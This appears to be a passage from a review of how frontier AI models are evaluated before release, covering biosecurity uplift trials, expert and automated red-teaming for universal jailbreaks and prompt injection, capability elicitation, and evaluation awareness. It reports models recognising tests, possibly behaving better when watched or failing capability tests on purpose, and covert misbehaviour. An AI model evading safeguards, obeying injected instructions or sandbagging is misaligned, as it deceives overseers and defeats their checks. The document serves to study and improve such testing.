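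The paper on the trial appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September 2026, still relies on this trial for evidence of what language models add to beginners' laboratory work. No laboratory trial with models released in 2026 seems to have been published, although one could be under way. The best evidence on physical work therefore comes from models more than a year old.

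METR concludes that a trial for every release is infeasible and proposes separate trials about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean. Testing several models in one trial would also spread the cost, since most of it comes from recruiting people and setting up the laboratory.

### Faster designs and what they give up

Moving the work from the laboratory to the computer saves the most time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems from eight benchmarks of questions and programming tasks. The longest took up to 13 hours. AI help raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports the effect as 4.16 times, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. The effect is large by either measure. On three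 of the four benchmarks with expert scores, beginners with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

Although the tasks were short, ten of the participants spent two months working through written questions, and Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the data collection. More participants would have saved time, because no single task takes longer than 13 hours. With a hundred participants, the written part might have taken about a week. The ability to save time by adding people is the main practical advantage over the laboratory trial, where every participant needs the full eight weeks.

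The drawback is that participants did no physical lab work. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests, from their combined results, that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and measures of success, so the gap between 3.5 and 1.42 can't be attributed to physical work alone.

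A trial can also use a short laboratory task. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees without laboratory experience a task that takes about three days. Three of the five who had ChatGPT completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who did not. Reliably detecting a difference that large (60% against 20%) would take about 20 people per group, so the pilot was too small to show whether AI helped. Staff also gave hints to people who got stuck.

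The pilot was still useful for observing how people work with a model. In an early version of the study, ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim for detailed observation, because people and settings vary too much for a simple significance test. Observation can show how AI helps or misleads people, but a developer deciding whether a model crosses a threshold also needs some idea of how large the effect is.

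*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study by Amazon, in which 527 non-experts (called "red teams" in the paper) wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios. One group planned without the AI model being tested on the first day and revised its plan with the model on the second. Two other groups planned for a single day, one with the model and one without.

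The two days of planning required a lot of other work. Amazon and its partner, the firm Nemesys Insights, invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered and went through manual vetting. The participants wrote about 700 plans. Specialists then rated each plan four to six times without knowing whether its author had used the model, for a total of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 ratings. Adding specialists could shorten the rating work, if enough qualified people exist, but extra staff could not shorten the eight weeks in the laboratory.

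Amazon ran this study on a model before release and found that it gave a material advantage only for radiological attacks. In response, the company added training data and updated its content filter, and when it repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. However, the criteria for a material advantage were strict. The improvement had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans, reach a tenth of the scale, and stay significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this kind of correction can hide real risks.

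Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists could only estimate whether they would work. Such estimates deserve some caution, because in the Active Site trial specialists and forecasters expected five times as many successes in the AI group as there were.

Developers also run small trials and report them in system cards and other safety documents. Vaccaro and colleagues list several, including an OpenAI study with 25 people per group and two Anthropic studies with eight and ten per group. With eight people per group, a trial that compares average scores can detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more at 80% power. With 25 per group, this threshold falls to 0.8, which is still a large effect in research on people.

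Results from these small trials vary. Anthropic had volunteers draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. In the trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card, the group with AI scored 2.1 times as high as the group without. In the trial for Claude 4, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 1.5 and no longer significant, while Claude Opus 4 reached 2.5. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials still contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. A small trial can justify extra caution if it finds a large effect, but finding no effect is not enough reason to relax.

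| Study | Participants | Time on the task | Main result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Speed |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | About three days per attempt | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without | Statistical power |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Up to 13 hours per task | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without | Physical work |
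| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | One or two days | Material advantage for radiological attacks only | Any test of whether the plans work |

### Whether these trials test the right people

Novices may be the wrong people to study. Someone with training in biology asks better questions and notices wrong answers, so a model probably becomes useful to experts before novices. If so, a developer that waits until novices succeed would learn of the danger late. Past attackers were not all novices either. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science.

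The reason to test novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million wants to kill on a large scale, a country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, while a profession of 200,000 biologists would have 0.2 on average. Even a small increase in what novices can do could therefore matter more than a larger increase among experts. Both groups matter, but trials with novices cover only one of them.

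Trials with experts would be slower still. According to METR, expert teams are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ more from one another than beginners do. Researchers can account for this by having each person do one task with AI and a similar one without, then comparing the two results. If a person's two results correlate at 0.5, this crossover trial needs only a quarter as many participants in total. That helps when experts are scarce, but each participant does two tasks in sequence, so the trial takes about twice as long, which is a problem when the release date is fixed.

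The other common complaint is that participants use the models badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong in a dish. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than beginners helped by the same kind of models. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% and the assisted beginners 25%. A trial may therefore measure people's lack of skill with AI more than the limits of the model.

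These mistakes are partly what the trial is meant to capture, since a real beginner would make them too. Heavier users in the Active Site trial were also not clearly more successful at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle much (an odds ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73). The complaint matters more when the trial has to inform a decision about the future, because a determined person can practise for months and others may build tools that make the model easier to use. METR's account lists both as reasons why a trial could underestimate the risk.

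More training for participants would help, and most of it need not delay a release. Instead of four hours of general advice, participants could get several days of practice on laboratory problems with an older model before the new one arrives. They cannot practise in advance with whatever the new model does differently.

### Benchmarks, forecasts and simulated participants as substitutes

The cheapest substitute would be a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting one to the results of past trials:

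U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

U is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is that benchmark's weight, estimated from past trials. A developer would enter a new model's scores and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crosses a threshold. Most reviews would then take days.

There is currently too little data to fit such a formula. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, of which only five have an uplift ratio, and those five cover four different tasks. At two new trials a year, adding ten more would take five years.

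Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which researchers run a few large trials, find the steps where AI helped or misled people, and turn those steps into automatic tests. One candidate comes from the Active Site trial, where wrong DNA sequences held the AI group back. If a new model gets those sequences right, the reassuring result from 2025 no longer applies to it, and a developer could learn this in an afternoon. Finding out what the new model adds to human ability would still take another trial.

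Expert forecasts are also quick, but in the one good comparison with a trial, the forecasters in the Active Site survey overestimated how well both groups would do. They also predicted that AI would more than double the success rate. One wrong forecast does not discredit the method, and the trial's result should improve later forecasts about beginners, but a developer still can't treat a panel's estimate as a measurement.

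A language model could also play the beginner, asking the new model for advice and trying to follow it. Thousands of these conversations could run in parallel, so computing power rather than calendar time would limit the pace. They might quickly show whether the advice is complete and consistent. But a simulated beginner cannot do physical lab work, and it probably knows more biology than the person it imitates. It would also have to reproduce habits that researchers discovered only by watching people, such as never thinking to upload a photograph.

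In Zhang and colleagues' results, models alone usually did better than people with models, so a simulation without people would often overstate what beginners can do. The exception was a question set called Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted beginners scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. A few participants had found questions from that set online, which may explain part of the beginners' lead. If it doesn't explain all of it, people sometimes add something of their own, and a simulation could then understate what beginners can do, which is the more dangerous error.

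## Searches by experts for dangerous behaviour

Uplift trials mostly study novices. In expert red-teaming, skilled people try to make the model do something dangerous, or look for a way past its safeguards, called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. Developers worry most about this kind because a serious attack needs many answers from the model, and finding a separate jailbreak for each would slow the attacker down.

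A single jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, and testers sometimes find one on the first day. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. As Gupta and colleagues point out, red-teaming alone cannot show how much a model helps non-experts in general, so it does not replace an uplift trial.

### How a campaign runs

The developer first recruits and vets testers, who need to understand both language models and the relevant field, such as virology or hacking. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

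The testers then need to know what counts as a failure. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked four private firms to look for universal jailbreaks, which had to produce forbidden answers to several test requests in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the testers could also see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the labels the filters assigned. A real attacker sees neither, so an hour of this testing should uncover more than an equally skilled attacker would in an hour.

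A tester tries an approach, studies the response and adjusts. When an approach works, the tester sends the developer a full record so that its staff can reproduce the attack. The developer repairs the system, for instance by retraining the model or changing a filter, and replays the attack along with variations on it. The testers then attack the repaired system, and the cycle repeats.

The four firms began on June 3, 2026 and worked for more than a month. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything they found. UK AISI went through the same cycle with OpenAI several times and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks each time, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

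### What more testers shorten

Adding testers shortens the search for jailbreaks but not the time needed to fix them. Suppose that in each round the testers need a day to find a jailbreak, the developer needs three days to fix it, and checking the fix takes another day. Four rounds take 20 days. With ten times as many testers, the search might take less than an hour per round, but the four rounds would still take more than 16 days. The developer would save more time by speeding up repairs than by adding testers.

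Testers also have to learn how a particular model refuses and what triggers its filters, and their later ideas build on their earlier finds. OpenAI works with the same firms over many launches so that they do not have to relearn everything each time. Some of the learning therefore happens before the review begins. Testers can do the rest only once they have the new system, because safeguards change too. GPT-5.6, for example, came with a new kind of filter that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes.

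The number of qualified testers sets another limit. If several developers want to hire the same few firms in the same month, some developers have to wait or accept a smaller team. A developer could also hire less experienced testers, but they would probably find less per hour.

The final retest is the easiest step to lose when time runs out, because it can't begin until the safeguards have been repaired. UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying how effective the final version was.

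### How long campaigns have lasted

The first three rows of this table are history, from a time when models and safeguards were much weaker.

| Model | Searchers | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside experts | Recruitment from August 2022; length of access not stated | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" in early 2024 | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | Outside red-teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | miclchen |
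| GPT-5 | Microsoft's AI Red Team | Several weeks in 2025 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | Public bounty for biological jailbreaks | April 28 to July 27, 2026 | Failure First |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private firms | More than a month from June 3, 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms | Not stated | OpenAI |

Calendar time is a poor measure of effort. Microsoft's team used more than 70 experts on several checkpoints of GPT-5, according to miclchen, so they could have done thousands of hours of searching in a few weeks. Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest investor, which makes its team less independent. GPT-4o's testers received versions from different stages of training and kept testing for about six weeks after the launch, so part of their work came too late to inform the release decision.

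OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological safety questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Testing started five days after the model's release and ran for 13 weeks, so all of the results came too late for the decision to release it. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 before the bounty on GPT-5.5 ended.

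Public searches can supply far more attempts than a private campaign. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month-long competition in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. They made more than two million attempts and caused about 60,000 violations, and every agent failed at least once. A safeguard that stops 97% of two million attempts would still let 60,000 through.

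### What a search that finds nothing rules out

Suppose testers find failures at a constant rate of r per hour, and each hour of search is independent of the others. The chance that H hours produce no find is

e^(−rH)

This chance falls to 5% when rH is about 3. If H hours of search find nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

r ≈ 3/H

Twenty experts searching for one 40-hour week put in a total of 800 hours. If they find nothing, the upper bound on the rate of finding failures is 3/800 per hour, or one per 267 hours, so the search has not ruled out failures that take an average of about 270 hours to find. It has a 5% chance of missing such a failure, and a 37% chance of missing one that takes an average of 800 hours to find.

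Whether this is good enough depends on how many people will attack the model after release. If a thousand equally skilled people each tried for an hour a day, a failure rate of one per 267 hours would produce more than three failures a day. Ruling out failures ten times as rare would take 8,000 hours of search. Twenty experts would need ten weeks, and 200 experts, if a developer could find that many, would need one week.

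More testers can make up for fewer weeks only if each tester's rate of finding failures stays constant, and it doesn't when testers learn. Suppose each tester starts with no chance of success and improves steadily with every hour on the model. If twenty testers find nothing in a week, that still puts an upper bound on their average rate during the week, but their rate by the end of it could be twice the average, and an attacker who keeps going will improve further. At that upper bound, one attacker working for four weeks has a 45% chance of finding a failure if the rate is constant, and a 91% chance if it improves steadily. In the extreme case, if a jailbreak takes one person 60 hours of accumulated insight, any number of people working separately for 40 hours each will miss it.

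Testers are not independent either, because those with similar training tend to try the same ideas first. If half of the 800 hours repeated what others had tried, the search would count as only 400 hours, and the bound would loosen to one failure per 133 hours. Sharing notes reduces repetition, but it can also steer everyone towards the same part of the problem.

Repairs weaken the bound too. If the twenty experts find a jailbreak after 600 hours and the developer fixes it, they test the repaired system only in the last 200 hours. Finding nothing in those hours gives a bound of one failure per 67 hours. The first 600 hours still provide some evidence if the repair didn't change the other defences, but a new filter or another round of training may change them. A developer that keeps making repairs until the day before launch will have almost no search hours on the version it releases.

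None of the four private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI does not say how many hours they searched, so outsiders cannot calculate a bound on the failure rate. If each firm had five people searching for four weeks, the total would be 3,200 hours and the bound would be about one failure per 1,070 hours. With a tenth of that time, the bound would be ten times higher. In its own searches, OpenAI had more access to the safeguards' inner workings and found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It added defences against them and was still testing these when it published the card.

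### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has the best figures on the time experts need. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer biological misuse requests and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to do the same with the second. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

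The two figures measure somewhat different work, though, because the expert broke the first system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the second. Part of the increase therefore comes from the developer closing a known gap, which is real progress but cannot be repeated for the same gap.

The increase also doesn't apply to every system or every danger. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said that the latest models from some developers took about 30 minutes to break, and those from others about five hours. A developer that reports only its best-defended category can make its safeguards look much stronger than most of them are.

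More capable models do not automatically resist attacks better. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science benchmark and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit). It attributes the gains in resistance mostly to the effort developers put into their defences. The six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026 are close to the seven hours from the earlier comparison, but they concern cyberattacks, a category that developers had generally defended less well than biology. The six hours could therefore reflect progress in defending that category without any further progress in biology.

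The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. When experts need seven hours to find one, a handful of them can show within a day or two that the safeguards fail, and most of the campaign is spent on repairs. If safeguards improved by another factor of 40, finding one jailbreak would take about 280 hours, or seven working weeks for one expert. The 800-hour search above would then miss it about 6% of the time. Better safeguards therefore require a longer review, because testers need more time to learn whether any failure remains.

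These times also measure only how long it takes to get a model to comply. The institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Subject experts still have to read the answers and judge whether they are dangerous.

### How far automated search shortens the work

Developers increasingly use one model to attack another. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how early automated red-teamers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that did not work. They have since become much stronger. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches had higher success rates than manual ones on most of its challenges. They did best on tasks that required systematic exploration, though people sometimes did better on creative ones.

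The largest reported gap between automated and human attackers comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), named after the attack model that OpenAI trained. OpenAI tested the model on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that another model reads while working for someone else. In OpenAI's copy of an earlier competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

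This comparison probably overstates the difference in skill. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that entrants in open competitions range from beginners to experts, and that automated attackers often make orders of magnitude more attempts. The number of attempts alone can produce a gap of this size. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 14 attempts per scenario succeeds in 13% of scenarios, and one who makes 180 succeeds in 84%. The extra attempts are still an advantage when review time is limited, because a developer can run them in parallel overnight.

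Automated search can save a lot of time. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (measured at the speed of an older Nvidia chip, the A100) searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Ten thousand A100s would finish this in about 70 hours. Automated search can also begin before the review. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks while training GPT-5.6, and the finished model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

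Even so, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search had succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark before repairs and on none afterwards, but the institute's jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. This shows that a very large automated search can miss failures that an outside team finds within hours. It does not show that people are better than automated tools at finding them, because jailbreaks and prompt injections are different problems and the institute may have used automated tools of its own.

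More computing power does not necessarily fix this. The 3/H bound applies only to failures that a given searcher can find. If an automated attacker never produces a certain kind of attack, its discovery rate for that kind stays at zero even after another 700,000 GPU-hours. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss unnatural inputs that automated methods find, while automated methods miss some strategies that people discovered and that work on many models. Hours of human and automated search therefore cannot simply be added.

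Machines can do a growing share of this work. A second-hand summary, gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, says that OpenAI still needs people for attacks that use images or span several messages. By September 2026, OpenAI was also testing Astra with automated attackers that adjust their strategy over several messages, though it had derived them from its internal red-teaming exercises. Once people have discovered an attack, machines can repeat and vary it on every later model.

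Replaying old attacks is quick, but it makes a new model look safer than it is. In one set of biological requests, Astra resisted 97.3% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%. OpenAI had instructed the attack models to break earlier GPT models, so the older model was bound to do badly. The result is more convincing because half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. But a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to Astra the way an attacker who studies it will.

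It makes sense for developers to run the automated search first, repair what it finds, and then give the experts a system without the easy failures. The experts can then spend their time on attacks that the automated search misses, but the remaining failures will take longer to find on average. If an expert finds a failure late in the review window, the developer must still repair and retest the system, however quickly the automated search finished.

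## Repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability

Measuring capabilities involves a cycle of testing and repair much like that of red-teaming, except that the evaluators repair their own test. A model may fail a hacking task because it cannot hack, or because the software that connects it to the computer cut off half the instructions. Elicitation is the work on prompts, tools, software and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that brings out the most a model can do. Until evaluators have done enough of it, a low score may only reflect weak testing.

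Fixable problems can cause a large share of a model's failed runs. When METR tested GPT-4o in 2024, it looked for the causes of 152 failed runs. It attributed 68 (45%) to real limits of the model and 78 (51%) to "spurious" causes that seemed easy to fix. An evaluator who stopped at the first score would have counted all 152 as evidence that the model lacked ability. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may fail less often for spurious reasons.

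### One cycle after another

METR (2024) published guidelines that describe the loop step by step. It called them informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

1. Run the model on a development set, a group of tasks reserved for practice.
2. Read the records of the failed runs and find the most important causes.
3. Sort the causes into spurious failures, real limits and tradeoffs.
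4. Change the prompts, tools or software, or train the model further.
5. Run the tasks again.

The evaluators wait until then to run the separate test set that gives the reported score. They can still fix spurious failures on that set, but they leave real failures as they are.

Sorting the failures takes judgement. A refusal on ethical grounds is spurious, because someone who can retrain the model could easily remove it. Giving up with most of the budget unused is also spurious, as is waiting for a human colleague who does not exist. Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept is a real limit. Checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out is a tradeoff, since telling the model to hurry would help on this task but might hurt on others. As a rule of thumb, an attentive person without subject expertise can spot and correct a spurious failure.

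Evaluators have to go through the cycles in order because they may have to fix one failure before they can diagnose the next. For example, a model that gets the format of its commands wrong at step 2 never reaches step 30, where it would have lost track of its earlier results.

If a run takes r days, the reading and repairs take d days, and p times the computing power makes the run p times as fast, then n cycles take

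T = n(r/p + d)

If each cycle takes one day for the run and two for reading and repairs, five cycles take 15 days. Ten times the computing power cuts this to 10.5 days, and no amount of computing power can cut it below 10. If reading and repairs take all three days, the five cycles take 15 days regardless of how many machines the evaluators have. More staff can shorten each cycle by sharing the reading, but the cycles still have to follow one another.

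One of the main things an evaluator gains from longer access is time for these cycles. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer window lets evaluators adapt, debug and rerun their tests, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability. Longer access also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

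### Two evaluations that ended before the loop did

OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, is an early example. METR had access to the smaller o1-mini for 12 days and o1-preview for six, according to miclchen. Neither model exceeded the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently set an upper bound on their abilities. A little work on the agent software had already raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. At three days a cycle, METR had time for two cycles with o1-preview.

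METR had more time with o3 in April 2025, two to three weeks, but tested it only with simple agent software. It expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The published scores were therefore probably too low, but readers could not tell by how much. METR also said that testing capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risk.

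### Gains from larger budgets and better software

Later experiments give some idea of the gap's size. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually limit how many a model can use on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also let the models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit more than one answer.

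| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
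| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little, partly because evaluators already ran them with large budgets. The mathematics figure is imprecise, since it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, because a problem counted as solved if any of a model's answers was right. In half of the runs, the model learned after each answer whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker usually gets such feedback, because an attack either works or doesn't, but someone following a model's advice on growing a virus may wait days for it.

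Hacking is also where larger token budgets have made the most worrying difference. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it can complete at a given success rate. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, at an 80% success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a shorter attack on an industrial system. The person running the model needed no special technical skill to get this gain.

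The institute and the evaluation company Irregular found some of this ability only after release, when they gave the models larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Evaluators had kept their limits low because earlier models rarely benefited from more. The price of a single run was hardly a reason, since an average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

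Evidence on the benefit of better agent software is mixed. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues find that the choice of software can matter nearly as much as the choice of model. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the developers' own coding agents did no better than METR's default software, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) offers a partial explanation. On its tasks, most of the gap between two pieces of agent software disappeared when the slower one got a longer budget, so the better software had mainly made the model faster.

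If that holds more widely, an evaluator with simple software and a large budget can skip some of the cycles, replacing part of the human work with computing power. But a larger budget doesn't help a model that receives truncated instructions or refuses the task.

### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. It released the model on February 5. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it concluded that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. In a summary that Apollo co-wrote for the system card, Anthropic states that the testing is evidence neither for nor against the model's alignment.

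Apollo was testing the model's tendencies, not its capabilities, but it also had too little time. It would have had to rebuild its tests before it could measure anything.

A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), it may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences. It could also fail a capability test on purpose.

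Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it reasons that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing this reasoning increased covert misbehaviour and adding it reduced covert misbehaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a different study, by Knecht and colleagues, in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Because these results differ so much, evaluators can't assume that a new model's behaviour will be unaffected, and they need more cycles to check.

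In each cycle, testers look for the detail that gave the test away, rewrite the scenario, and run it again to see whether the model's behaviour changes along with its remarks about being tested. The detail can be small. For example, during training Opus 4.6 suspected a test because a database it had to use was empty.

A model can mention being tested less often while recognising tests more often, so fewer remarks do not show that the rewriting has worked. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models directly, Opus 4.6 recognised a single test conversation 45.5% of the time, and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%.

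Looking inside the model could save some of these cycles. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier using internal activity could partly separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Both methods require access to the model's internals, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators can often only send questions and read the answers.

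### When to stop

The loop has no natural end, since another week might always turn up another improvement. Evaluators can stop when their efforts no longer raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues define such a plateau for token budgets by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The gain g is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add at the current rate. A value below one point counts as a plateau. By this rule, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget, while all ten models on the institute's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The rule is unreliable for small test sets. With 12 mathematics problems and five runs of each, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 5.5 points to g.

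In some evaluations, performance may still be rising at the largest token budget an evaluator can afford. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with up to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving, although the gains from each further increase eventually shrank.

A flat curve also shows only that more tokens no longer help with the current set-up, and a new tool could make it rise again. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators therefore examine the failures themselves. They fix every spurious failure and stop once they have dealt with all the major types, or with the five biggest if new types keep appearing. But a team can reach this point because it has run out of ideas. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that even fine-tuning can miss an ability, for example because a model does better with strategies no human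 would use than by imitating human demonstrations. METR suggests having a second team try to beat the first team's result, which is a good check but takes more time.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's code of practice sets a different target, which is for elicitation to match both the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. The institute found descriptions of elicitation work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from the five other developers it examined.

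Evaluators can easily match a misuser's spending when a run costs $10, but matching the time available to misusers is much harder, because they can go on for months after release, with better tools and cheaper tokens. Developers' frameworks differ on whether to allow for this. As *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) quotes them, OpenAI tests with the best "presently-available" agent software, while Google DeepMind wants to assess systems that people "will likely" build with the model. Google DeepMind's aim is more useful for a release that developers may be unable to take back, but evaluators cannot test with software that doesn't exist yet.

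Evaluators can add a safety margin instead. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated its time-horizon trend aggressively over the next six months and judged that further development would still pose low risk from the threats it studied if the trend held. It also relied on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. Adding a margin takes almost no calendar time, but the margin has to be large enough. On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the small token budget, so six months of progress would multiply it by 2.4. Using the larger budget alone multiplied it by seven, equivalent to about 13 months of progress. A six-month margin would therefore have been too small for a cyber test on the small budget. METR tested different skills, so its own margin may have been adequate.

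Evaluators can also use the failures they have already read to make an upper estimate of the model's score. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks and half of the 60 failures look spurious. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to count those 30 runs as successes, which raises the score to 70. This probably overstates the model's ability, because some of those runs would have failed later for a real reason. But if even 70 is clearly below the danger threshold, the evaluators can stop after one cycle instead of five. When time is short, this is more useful than a second cycle that raises the score to 50 but gives no upper estimate.

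A score above the threshold should also end the search, since one convincing success proves the model has the ability, but the threshold may turn out to be poor. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, describes a test in which experimental agent software helped the model achieve a 427-fold speed-up, against a threshold of 100-fold. Anthropic then based its conclusion about the model's autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions.

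### How much of the loop AI agents can run

If AI agents could read the failures and make the repairs, d would shrink and more computing power would speed up most of the loop. Agents already do much of this. In one audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 20 agents in parallel, collected their findings and had a model propose 20 new directions for the next round. It repeated this about fifty times, which would have taken a human team about 150 days at three days a round.

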